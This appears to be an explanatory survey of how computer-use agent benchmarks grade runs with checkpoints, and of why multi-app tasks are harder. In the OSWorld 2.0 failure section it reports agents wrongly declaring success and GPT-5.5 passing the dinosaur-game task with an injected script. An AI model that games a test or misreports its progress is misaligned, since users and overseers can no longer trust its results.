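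Checking the end state suits these tasks because the right answer can change during the task. In one task, a new email arrives that affects an expense claim the agent is filling in. An entry that was correct before the email may be wrong afterwards, and a grader that had already given credit for it would overstate the agent's progress. But an agent that attaches the right receipt and later deletes it by accident gets no credit for having found it, whereas AgentBoard's formula would have preserved that credit.

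Long tasks with many checkpoints can produce a wide gap between partial and full scores. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 in its best configuration completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%.

### Code or a judge model

*OSWORLD 2.0* uses ordinary code, the most predictable option, wherever possible to decide whether the agent satisfied each checkpoint. It uses a judge model with a list of yes-or-no criteria for questions that are hard to check with code, such as whether an email suits its context. The judge model contributes 11.53% of the total score and at most half the score on any one task.

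TheAgentCompany also uses both code and a judge model to score checkpoints. For a software task, Python code checks whether the agent copied the right code repository, built the program and started the server. For a finance task, a judge model decides whether the agent contacted the correct finance director about ambiguous questions.

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves all these decisions to a judge model. Its 181 tasks use 17 common Windows applications, and most tasks need at least two. A language model proposed the checkpoints, and an automated step then removed any wording tied to a particular action. For example, a checkpoint might require that the target file is open, rather than that the agent clicked a certain button. People checked the results. The benchmark has about five checkpoints per task.

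After a run, the judge receives the action history and gives a yes or no for each checkpoint. The intermediate score, S_int, is the share of checkpoints with a yes. The judge decides separately whether the final state is correct, which gives S_final. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, for example because a file is missing. These have only a final score, which the agent earns by recognising the problem.

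WindowsWorld compared its judge's decisions on 518 checkpoints with those of two human graders. Agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Kappa was slightly lower, at 0.83, for decisions on the final result.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that converse with a user. It extends AgentBoard's progress rate by replacing the pattern-matching code with a judge model, and the subgoals with "grading notes" that describe what should happen. A note can cover an intermediate state, a tool call or the agent's reply to the user. This avoids having to write new grading software for each set of tasks.

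The paper also proposes a score for repeated attempts that counts only the best one. If an agent reaches 40%, 60% and 80% of the subgoals in three attempts at a task, it scores 80%, although its average is 60%. The best attempt indicates what an agent can do, but a user who runs it once should expect a result closer to the average.

In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) use both code and judge models to grade KNOWS, a benchmark where agents research a subject on the web and present it in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. For instance, code can check the colour of a title, while a model judges whether an image fits the theme. An expert agreed with the graders on 82% of 100 sampled decisions, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement was higher in WindowsWorld, but the tasks differ too much for the figures to show which method is better.

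Gill and colleagues estimate that each KNOWS task, including its grading program, took 9 to 18 hours of expert time to create. Mobile-Bench's text matching is cruder but takes much less work to extend to new tasks.

The main differences between the designs are as follows:

| Benchmark | What the grader inspects | When it checks | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | State of the environment | After each step | Code |
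| WebCanvas | Page addresses and elements | During the run | Code, with a language model for matches of meaning |
| Mobile-Bench | Text in the action history | From the record of the run | Text matching |
| TheAgentCompany | Files, services and action history | After the run | Mostly code, some judge models |
| CRAB | State of the phone and desktop | After each action | Code |
| MCPWorld | Signals inside the app | As events happen | Code |
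| OSWorld 2.0 | Final state | After the run | Mostly code, some judge models |
| WindowsWorld | Action history and final state | After the run | Judge model |
| KNOWS | Finished file and some browsing history | After the run | Code and judge models |

### One run, four scores

Two graders who agree on every detail of a run can still give it very different scores if they combine those details differently. KNOWS illustrates this by reporting four scores for the same runs. Each task has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint contains several smaller evaluation steps.

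Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and checkpoint j has S_j steps, of which the agent gets k_j right. The four scores are:

- Success rate (SR): 1 if the agent gets every step right, otherwise 0.
- Average successful checkpoints (ASC): the number of checkpoints where k_j = S_j, divided by C.
- Average checkpoint fraction (ACF): (1/C) × Σ (k_j ÷ S_j).
- Step fraction (SF): Σ k_j ÷ Σ S_j.

ASC gives credit only for whole checkpoints. ACF gives partial credit within each checkpoint and then averages the checkpoints, so they all count equally. SF ignores the checkpoints and counts every step equally.

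One KNOWS task is to make a slide deck about the history of video games for a seventh-grade class. It has four checkpoints with 22 steps in total. Here are two invented runs:

| Checkpoint | Steps | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title slide | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Content slides | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Summary slide | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Images on the content slides | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Success rate | | 0% | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | | 25% | 0% |
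| Average checkpoint fraction | | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| Step fraction | | 72.7% | 81.8% |

In run A, the agent makes a perfect title slide, puts one citation in the wrong corner and doesn't invite questions at the end. It adds no images to the content slides, so it fails all four steps there. The run scores 0%, 25%, 66% or 73%, depending on the formula. Under TheAgentCompany's formula, with one point for each step, it would score 36%.

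In run B, the agent makes one small mistake in every checkpoint. It gets more steps right than in run A, and most teachers would probably prefer run B's deck because it has nearly everything they asked for. But run B's ASC is zero because the agent doesn't complete any checkpoints. Which run is better therefore depends on the score, since run A does better on whole checkpoints but worse on both fractions.

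The difference between ACF and SF is smaller and comes from the number of steps in each checkpoint. Under ACF, one step on the summary slide is worth 6.25 percentage points and one step on the content slides about 3.1, because the content slides have twice as many steps. Under SF, every step is worth about 4.5 points. The missing images in run A lowered its score by 25 points under ACF but only 18 under SF.

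Steps within a checkpoint can also depend on one another. If a slide has no image, the agent can't get credit for the image's position or for the caption naming its source. The agent then loses credit several times for one omission, and the number depends on how finely the designers divided the checkpoint.

Real agents' scores show the same spread. The best agent Gill and colleagues tested was Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, running Claude Opus 4.7. On the 110 tasks, it had a success rate of 2.7%, an ASC of 35.4%, an ACF of 70.0% and an SF of 64.7%. Unlike in run A, its ACF was higher than its SF, which means Comet tended to do worse on the checkpoints with more steps.

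## What do checkpoints show about planning that a pass rate hides?

Checkpoints can distinguish between failed runs that a pass rate counts the same. They can also hint at whether the agent made a planning error (a wrong choice of app, subtask, order or stopping point) or an execution error (such as a missed click).

### What a missed checkpoint suggests

An agent might be asked to find a flight, check the route to the airport and send both to a friend. The task could have checkpoints for opening the travel, map and messaging apps, entering the right airport in the map, and sending the message.

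| Result | Likely problem | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the map app | Planning: it chose the wrong apps or didn't move on to the next one | It got stuck on a button in the travel app, or found the route some other way |
| It opened the map app but didn't enter the right airport | Execution, or losing track of information | It planned the wrong subtask, or entered the airport in a way the grader missed |
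| It met every checkpoint except sending the message | Failure to finish, or to check the result | Sending was the hardest step, or the check was faulty |

Deng and colleagues break down one set of Mobile-Bench results, for the simplest tasks, by type of app. They don't name the model, but the averages are close to GPT-4's. On the 18 travel tasks, the agent satisfied the app checkpoint 83% of the time but passed only 39% of the tasks, so most of the failures came after it had reached the right app. Runs averaged about eight of the ten allowed steps, so some probably ran out of steps. Deng and colleagues also say it is hard to tell when a travel task is complete, so the judge may have caused some of the failures.

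On the 30 social tasks, the agent passed 77% but satisfied the app checkpoint on 57%, so at least six runs passed while missing that checkpoint. The judge may have been too generous, or the agent may have reached the goal without leaving the app's name in the action history, for instance through an implicit intent. Those six missed checkpoints probably shouldn't be read as planning errors.

### Similar pass rates, different progress

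Deng and colleagues tested four models, all long out of date, on Mobile-Bench's three groups of tasks. Each cell below gives the pass rate, the level-one score (right apps) and the level-two score (all checkpoints), in percent.

| Model | One app, one task | One app, several tasks | Several apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 44.58 / 46.08 / 34.85 | 27.67 / 43.67 / 29.13 | 8 / 28.74 / 21.39 |
| LLaMA-70B | 56.62 / 56.62 / 63.12 | 54 / 61 / 62.73 | 13.5 / 39.98 / 41.21 |
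| GPT-3.5 | 64.94 / 66.75 / 76.21 | 64 / 67 / 71.29 | 15.5 / 43.16 / 44.09 |
| GPT-4 | 80.96 / 81.57 / 83.76 | 63 / 72.66 / 77.35 | 26.5 / 61.34 / 52.98 |

In the middle group, GPT-3.5 passed 192 of 300 tasks and GPT-4 passed 189, but GPT-4's level-two score was six points higher. Deng and colleagues found in the output files that weaker models sometimes passed despite stopping before the task was complete. GPT-3.5's shorter runs (12.06 steps on average, against 13.94 for GPT-4) fit this explanation, but they don't report how many passes were wrong. GPT-4 may also have followed the expected path more closely, which would raise its level-two score without making it more successful.

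On the simplest tasks, some of LLaMA-13B's runs passed with checkpoints missing. If every passing run had satisfied all its checkpoints, the level-two score would have been at least 44.58%, but it was 34.85%. Deng and colleagues again attribute this to runs that stopped too early but were counted as successes, though an agent would also lose credit if it tapped an icon instead of sending the expected command.

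On these simple tasks, every model's pass rate is within two points of its level-one score, so reaching the right app seems to have been nearly enough to pass. Some tasks, such as "Help me open the map", require little more than that, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

The multi-app results are the most informative about planning. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 18 points at level one but only nine at level two. Level two includes the app checkpoints, so the gap on its other checkpoints must be even smaller. It is about six points if apps make up 21% of the checkpoints, as they do in the whole dataset, and all checkpoints count equally. GPT-4's main advantage was therefore in reaching the right apps, which can't be seen from the pass rates (26.5% and 15.5%). Reaching an app also depends on leaving the previous one in time, so the level-one scores don't measure only how well each model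 chose apps.

### Removing the plan and the notes

Deng and colleagues also removed two parts of their GPT-4 agent: the plan it makes at the start, and the "thought", the note it writes after each action. This is a useful check on the inference from checkpoints, because it weakens the agent in a known way. The results on 50 of the simplest tasks were:

| Agent | Average steps | Level one | Level two | Pass rate |
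|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.63 | 82% | 79.74% | 76% |
| Without notes | 8.86 | 82% | 29.16% | 24% |
| Without a plan | 3.98 | 76% | 74.54% | 72% |

Without notes, the agent reached the right apps as often as before but missed most of the later checkpoints, as one would expect if it were losing track of its progress. But each note also proposes the next action, so removing the notes removes that proposal as well as the record of what happened. Deng and colleagues think the app score didn't fall because the API calls handled most of the app selection.

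Removing the plan made little difference on these tasks, with three fewer app checkpoints and two fewer passes.

The test on single-app tasks with several parts is harder to interpret because two tables label the complete agent's scores differently. The main table gives 63% as the pass rate, 72.66% for level one and 77.35% for level two. The later table, which reports this test, lists 77 under the pass rate, 63 under level one and 72.66 under level two. As printed there, the pass rate falls from 77% to 20% without notes and to 62% without a plan.

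Moving the headings to match the main table would leave the pass rate without notes at 63% but lower the level-one score to 18.31%, which is hard to believe. The complete agent's average of 13.94 steps is also the same as for all 300 tasks, although this test supposedly used 200. Removing the plan probably did hurt, since the pass rate falls by 15 points or 11, depending on the reading of the headings. The sizes of the effects are uncertain.

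### OSWorld 2.0: half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

The fullest evidence on agents from 2026 comes from *OSWORLD 2.0*, which has 108 long desktop tasks with about 27 checkpoints each. XLANG Lab built 31 websites, most of them copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and online banking, so that every run starts from the same state. About 65% of the tasks require at least two apps or services. The information an agent needs may be in an old email or a form submitted earlier, and in some tasks new messages arrive during the run. If information is missing, the agent can ask a simulated user, which is a model that answers from a limited set of facts.

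A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible and that the checkpoints covered the main work. The team then ran several leading agents to look for loopholes and for valid solutions that the grader had missed.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. The last column below gives the average score on unfinished tasks, which can be calculated from the completion rate and the partial score because every completed task scores 100%. The results are for runs of up to 500 steps.

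| Model | Completed | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
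| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

On Mobile-Bench, checkpoints separated two models with similar pass rates. Here, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score when both could take several actions per step, but Opus 4.7 completed five or six more tasks. That isn't a large difference, and Opus 4.7's completion rate changed by nearly as much when it was limited to one action per step.

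### How the runs failed

The XLANG Lab team also read the action histories and concluded that agents could usually click and write code well enough, but lost track of the task as a whole.

In one task, an agent fills in a purchase-order workbook using a manager's rules from a team chat. While the agent works, one message makes an exception for a single item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed a late approval for one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. A pass rate counts both runs as failures, but separate checkpoints for the approval and the protected row would distinguish the missed update from the bad edit.

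Another task is to apply for a visa document. The financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway instead of asking the user for a new certificate. In other tasks, agents forgot instructions about file formats or names, or submitted work without checking it.

The team also sorted the agents' activity into categories and found that recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7% of it for every model. The team expects more self-checking to bring large gains on long tasks. This is plausible, but the low figure doesn't establish it. An agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't noticed, so more time for repairs may not help unless the agent also gets better at noticing mistakes.

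The team labelled the problems in each run for four models. The table shows the percentage of the 108 runs with each label, and a run can have more than one label.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result didn't match the requirements exactly | 85.2 | 84.3 | 89.8 | 95.4 |
| Stopped too early or wrongly declared success | 83.3 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
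| Poor planning or drift from the goal | 48.1 | 53.7 | 41.7 | 81.5 |
| Misread or couldn't use what was on the screen | 20.4 | 46.3 | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| Ran out of steps or time | 0.9 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 31.5 |
| Possible fault in the grader or environment | 42.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 30.6 |

GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, including those for its own runs, and people checked them. The label for stopping early is broad, since it covers any run that ended before the agent had checked the result enough. Even so, Deng and colleagues blamed premature stopping in 2024, and it still seems common in much stronger models.

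The conclusion that agents can operate the screen well enough fits GPT-5.5 best, which did most of its work through code and files. About half of the runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a problem with the screen. For Sonnet, screen problems were more common than poor planning.

The team also concludes that agents are weakest when they have to recover or keep track of information that the instructions don't give. The case studies support this, but most of the scores don't. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.4% on tasks that require inferring unstated information and 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, both slightly above its overall average. Its partial score was lower on tasks where new information arrives during the run (45.1%), but it completed three of those ten tasks, about twice its usual rate. Its average was even lower on tasks that involve following a tutorial, at 43.2%.

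The team warns against reading causes directly from these scores. An agent can miss a checkpoint despite having the relevant skill, or satisfy one without using it. The team therefore labelled each run by whether the agent handled a given difficulty, was blocked by it, or never really faced it. In the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it, but lost points because the grader handled the format of its answers badly. In a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 got a passing score by adding a script to the page that read the image and pressed the keys, so the run didn't test whether the agent could react in time from screenshots, which was the task's purpose.

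### Completion falls on longer tasks

Two annotators estimated how long each OSWorld 2.0 task would take a skilled person. The team then compared completion rates across five groups of tasks:

| Estimated time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
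| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The groups are small, but GPT-5.5 fairly clearly did worse on longer tasks. It completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and only one of the 38 longer ones.

The team attributes this to the growing amount of work and to errors in keeping track of information. Part of the fall could also come from errors compounding over checkpoints, as they do over steps. An agent that satisfied each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently, would complete 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints but only 8% of those with 50. If longer tasks have more checkpoints, completion would fall even if the agent's planning did not get worse.

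Partial scores would stay at 95% in that example, so they could help separate the two explanations. The team writes that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks, but also reports that 76.3% of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours had an average partial score below 30% across five models. Two of the five models were weak overall, which lowers the average, but this result is still hard to reconcile with high partial scores on long tasks. It suggests that many agents did worse throughout these tasks rather than just missing a step or two.

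Short tasks weren't reliably easy either. Of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% had an average partial score above 70%. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but the close button has moved by the time an agent has studied a screenshot and clicked.

### Results since mid-2026

Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, hosts a leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0*, which in early December 2026 included these results for runs of up to 500 steps:

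| Model | Completed | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% | 48% |

The leaderboard lists two completion rates for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort, 13 points apart, with no explanation for the difference. The lower one matches the official result that Wang and colleagues used when they tested their hybrid interface. The higher one, 44.33%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so it may leave some tasks out.

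Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 5 are different again. It completed 39.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 75.4%, according to Zeeb (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7% and 77.9%. These runs used a later version of the tasks, and any Fable run in which the model's safeguards intervened scored zero.

The companies' later tables give only partial scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists 72.6% for the model on the tasks that work without internet access. On the offline tasks of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 89.3% for Fable 5.2, released in November, and 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The same page lists 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, about seven points above OpenAI's figure, so some of the apparent progress comes from changes in the tasks or the setup.

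It is hard to infer what share of tasks Claude Fable 5.2 completes from its partial score of 89.3%. It completes about 73% if its unfinished runs average 60%, like those of Claude Opus 5, but about 47% if they average 80%.

### Near success, or easy credit?

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, which could mean that it nearly finished many tasks, or that it passed the easy checkpoints and failed the hard ones.

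In OSWorld 2.0, an agent came close to completing the reimbursement task. Over 493 steps, it read the travel policy, found the receipts, checked them against bank records, took the employee number from an old report and submitted the claim. It scored 76%, losing credit for details of the daily allowance and some missing images in the attachments. A person could probably correct these much faster than they could prepare the whole claim. Some other runs lost points because of faults in the grader, as in the visa task, so they were closer to success than their scores suggest.

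Most unfinished runs weren't this close. Claude Opus 4.8's unfinished runs averaged 43%, and across the models whose behaviour the team studied, the median score of all runs that earned any credit was 44%. An average can hide a mix of near misses and total failures, and the paper is inconsistent about how many runs scored zero. For GPT-5.5, the figure is 19% in the text, but the table of outcomes implies about 6%. Without the zeros, GPT-5.5's unfinished runs would average about 54% using the first figure or 45% using the second, still far from complete.

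Giving Claude Opus 4.7 more steps mostly earned it partial credit on tasks it still failed. When its limit rose from 300 steps to 500 (with one action per step), its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its completion rate rose only from 13% to 13.9%, or about one more task. This suggests that the agent had not been close to finishing most of the tasks it failed at 300 steps.

The XLANG Lab team claims more broadly that extra inference (more computation during a run) raises partial credit but not completion. Their own comparison doesn't support this well. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much output as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only five points higher, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks against GPT-5.5's 13%. Raising Claude Opus 5's effort from low to maximum also increased completion by at least nine points, whichever of the leaderboard's duplicate entries are compared.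 More thinking seems to help agents finish tasks, though a higher step limit alone often doesn't.

For the models of mid-2026, a high partial score mostly reflected the easier parts of a task. Claude Opus 5 gets closer to finishing, scoring 54% to 60% on the tasks it fails, but it still leaves a lot undone on average. Scores for individual tasks would be more informative than the average because they would separate runs at 95% from runs at 30%.

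The share of checkpoints an agent passes doesn't measure how much work remains for the user. In one engineering task, an agent spent 202 steps building a 3D model of a bracket from a drawing and scored 35%. The bracket looked plausible but had the wrong geometry, and starting again might be quicker for an engineer than finding and fixing every wrong dimension.

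## What makes tasks across several apps harder?

Agents usually complete far fewer multi-app tasks than single-app ones. But multi-app tasks also tend to be longer, and researchers often write and grade them differently, so a lower pass rate alone doesn't show that moving between apps makes tasks harder.

### The extra demands

Besides operating each app, an agent in a multi-app task has to choose which apps to use, put them in order, decide when it has finished with one, carry information to the next, and keep the apps consistent with one another.

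Choosing an app is hard when the request is vague. Deng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for pictures related to Beijing. A person would probably try a search engine or a map app, but a model may react to the word "pictures" and spend the whole run in the phone's photo gallery, which has no pictures related to Beijing.

A car rental task from the phone benchmark *AndroidLens* involves most of the other demands. The agent has to compare the price of a one-day rental in two travel apps, Fliggy and Meituan, and stop on the page with the lower price. Only one of the 26 steps in the recorded human solution is a press of the home button, so switching apps takes very little work. The agent also has to recognise when it has found a usable price in the first app, remember that price while it repeats the search in the second, and go back if the first was cheaper. The comparison is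 valid only if both searches use the same place and date.

Agents can also fail when switching between apps. In one WindowsWorld run described by Li and colleagues, an agent copied data from Excel, failed to switch to Word, and pasted the data back into the Excel sheet without checking which window was active.

A hybrid agent may also have to plan without knowing which tools the next app offers, as in Fan and colleagues' setup.

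*AndroidLens* has 298 cross-app tasks, which fall into eight kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Sharing | Buy cinema tickets in one app and send a screenshot of them through another |
| Clipboard | Copy a recipe's ingredients from a web search into a notes app |
| Redirection | Tap a restaurant's location in a travel app and get directions in Google Maps |
| Authorisation | Log in to a new app with a Weibo account |
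| Tool call | Choose emergency contacts from the address book in the phone's settings |
| Comparison | Find which of two coffee shops from Yelp is the shorter walk in Google Maps, then save it in Yelp |
| Information aggregation | Read five Quora posts and note the three dishes they mention most |
| Multi-round interaction | Find four restaurants in Uber Eats, send each link to a friend on Telegram, then ask which one to go to |

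(A "tool call" here means using one of the phone's built-in functions, not making an API call.)

In redirection tasks, the phone opens the second app and can pass the location along, so the agent may have nothing to remember. Aggregation requires the agent to read, count and remember before it writes anything. An average score for "cross-app tasks" therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each type.

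### Mobile-Bench's three groups

Mobile-Bench divides its 832 tasks into three groups:

- SAST (single app, single task) has 332 real requests to a phone's voice assistant, such as "Help me open the map".
- SAMT (single app, multiple tasks) has 300 tasks, some real and some written by GPT-4. One is to open the map and navigate to the Eiffel Tower.
- MAMT (multiple apps, multiple tasks) has 200 tasks, all written by GPT-4. Deng and colleagues gave it six randomly chosen apps at a time and asked for tasks that use two to four of them.

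GPT-4's pass rate as an agent fell from 80.96% on single-app, single-task tests (SAST) to 63% on single-app, multi-task tests (SAMT) and 26.5% on multi-app, multi-task tests (MAMT). Deng and colleagues read the output files and describe "greedy exploration", in which an agent keeps working in the current app because it can't tell when to move on. They also found that agents became worse at judging their progress as the action history grew. They don't count how often either problem occurred.

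*AndroidLens* offers some support for the second point. It tested models with only the overall goal, and again with an instruction for the current step. The step instruction raised Mobile-Agent-E's score for matching the recorded human action from 50.0% to 75.0%. The paper concludes that models have trouble working out which stage of a task they have reached. But a step instruction does all of the planning for the agent, so the test can't separate losing track from planning badly. The scores also combine single-app and cross-app tasks.

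On Mobile-Bench, two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-70B, did almost as well on tasks with several subtasks in one app (SAMT) as on simple single-app tasks (SAST). Their scores then fell by more than 40 points on tasks across several apps (MAMT). This suggests that adding apps made tasks much harder for them than adding subtasks within one app did. However, the judge sometimes passed weaker models that had stopped too early, which may have inflated their SAMT scores.

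### Length could explain the Mobile-Bench results

GPT-4 also took far more steps on tasks across several apps, averaging 44.86 of the 50 allowed on MAMT, compared with 13.94 on SAMT and 3.79 on SAST.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of steps could matter. GPT-4 passed 81% of tasks in an average of 3.79 steps. If it had the same chance of getting every step right and never recovered from a mistake, it would have gotten about 94.6% of steps right. At that rate, it would pass about 46% of 14-step tasks and 8% of 45-step tasks. GPT-4 did better than that on both SAMT and MAMT.

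MAMT's average step count overstates how many steps the tasks need, because failed runs often continue to the limit. But even if every failed run used all 50 steps, the successful ones would have averaged about 30. The same calculation gives a pass rate of 19% for 30-step tasks, still below the actual 26.5%. So length alone could account for the whole fall in pass rate, although this doesn't prove that it did.

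Limited memory also makes these tasks harder. On MAMT, the agent keeps only its last 20 actions, so it would finish a 30-step run without a record of its first steps.

Even the full history would not have helped much with carrying information, since it records what the agent did, not what it read. The model's notes don't make up for this, because the prompt doesn't ask the model to write down facts that the agent will need later. In the published algorithm, the model also doesn't receive its old note when it writes a new one. If the agent reads a departure time without tapping or typing it, it will probably lose that time within a step or two.

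Some MAMT tasks don't need this kind of memory, because the user's request already contains the places and dates. On the tasks that do need it, the low scores reflect this program as much as they reflect GPT-4.

### SPA-Bench: succeeding two or three times in a row

*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) tested phone agents on 300 single-app tasks and 40 cross-app tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The best agent, M3A running on GPT-4o, passed 54.4% of the single-app tasks but only 15% (six) of the cross-app ones.

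Of the cross-app tasks, 30 use two apps and ten use three. If each app's part were as hard as a complete single-app task, and success in one app didn't affect success in the next, M3A would pass about 30% of the two-app tasks (0.544²) and 16% of the three-app tasks (0.544³), or ten or eleven tasks in total.

Six agents attempted both groups and passed more than a quarter of the single-app tasks. At the same success rate, they would have had about 95 passes in total on the cross-app tasks. The calculation above gives 34, and they had 20. Most of the drop could therefore come from having to succeed two or three times in a row. Moving between apps may explain the other 14 lost passes, but the parts of a cross-app task may also differ in difficulty from the single-app tasks.

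Grading could also account for some of the gap. For a single-app task, a program looks for expected text in the screenshots, and GPT-4o then judges the run. For a cross-app task, a model first splits the run into one segment per app, following a fixed order, and the run fails if the split isn't valid or any segment fails. This method agreed less well with human graders, with an F1 score of 0.845, compared with 0.926 for English single-app tasks and 0.884 for Chinese ones. F1 combines false passes and missed passes, and a perfect grader scores 1.

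Chen and colleagues blame the low scores partly on agents losing context or forgetting earlier actions. They point to OdysseyAgent, which its developers trained for cross-app work. It sometimes completed the part of a task within one app but failed at the transition to the next. It passed none of the cross-app tasks, but it also passed under 4% of the single-app tasks, so its problems weren't limited to transitions.

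The data on stopping fits the explanation that agents don't know when to leave an app. When M3A declared a single-app English task complete, it was wrong 24% of the time. In a multi-app task, an agent similarly has to judge when it has finished with each app. It can miss information by leaving too early or waste steps by staying too long.

### Is choosing the app the main obstacle?

*MVISU-Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers examine app choice separately. Its "vague" tasks, such as "I'm hungry", name no app, while its multi-app tasks always name the apps, as in a request to find a cooking video on YouTube and paste the link into a WeChat group.

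The table shows pass rates for three models in the agent program Mobile-Agent-V2.

| Model and language | Single-app | Vague | Multi-app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 77.1% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, English | 60.0% | 55.6% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, English | 74.3% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 52.5% | 66.7% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, Chinese | 60.0% | 58.3% | 35.5% |
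| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Chinese | 60.0% | 77.8% | 22.6% |

Huang and colleagues also ran these models in two other agent programs. In all 18 combinations of model, program and language, the pass rate was higher on vague tasks than on multi-app ones. Picking an app for a loose request therefore seems easier than working through several apps the user named.

This comparison is limited because vague requests usually need only one app and so don't test whether an agent can put together a set of three. They also allow more acceptable results, since many different meals would satisfy a hungry user.

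Gemini passed 60% of single-app tasks in both English and Chinese. If a two-app task were equivalent to two independent single-app tasks, Gemini would pass 36% of them, and it passed 35.7% and 35.5%. Claude came fairly close to its predicted rate in English (55% predicted, 50% actual) but fell well short in Chinese (36% predicted, 22.6% actual). If crossing apps adds difficulty of its own, the amount seems to vary with the model and the apps. The groups have only 35 to 62 tasks each, so the smaller differences could be chance.

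### WindowsWorld's difficulty levels

WindowsWorld has newer models and more multi-app tasks. About 78% of its tasks use at least two applications, and the average is 2.4. Agents can act only through the screen. Li and colleagues divide the tasks into four levels:

- L1 tasks use one application. An example is to format a settings file in VS Code and save it.
- L2 tasks go through several applications in sequence, such as cropping a logo in Paint and emailing it with Thunderbird.
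- L3 tasks add conditions or reasoning. In one, the agent calculates quarterly growth from a spreadsheet, completes a Word report and emails it.
- L4 tasks are impossible, and the agent has to recognise this.

Gemini 3 Flash, using screenshots and the accessibility tree, got the best results. The number of tasks at each level can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Level | Tasks | Minimum steps, average | Step limit | Checkpoint score | Pass rate |
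|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 39 | 9.67 | 15 | 67.5% | 35.9% |
| L2 | 80 | 18.13 | 25 | 49.2% | 17.5% |
| L3 | 50 | 27.81 | 40 | 38.6% | 14.0% |
| L4 | 12 | – | 20 | – | 16.7% |

The pass rate halves from L1 to L2, while the minimum number of steps nearly doubles. The pass rate falls much less from L2 to L3, although L3 tasks are even longer and need more reasoning.

Some of the other models' results are weak evidence about multi-app work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed no L1 tasks from screenshots, although the older Claude 4 Sonnet had completed about 40% of OSWorld's tasks using only the screen. Something about the setup, probably the way models had to specify where to click, seems to have stopped Sonnet 4.5 from working properly even in one application.

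Li and colleagues also recorded where each run on the L2 and L3 tasks first missed a checkpoint. Gemini 3 Flash, working from screenshots, missed the first checkpoint in 23.1% of runs and passed the first but missed the second in another 26.2%. Gemini 3 Pro missed the first in 39.2%.

Early checkpoints often involve only one application. In the logo task, the first three are to open the image, make it square and save it, and only the fourth involves the email. An agent that fails to open the image hasn't failed because of the transfer to Thunderbird. The longer request may have confused it, or it may have made a mistake that it could also have made in a single-app task.

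### Comparing tasks of equal length

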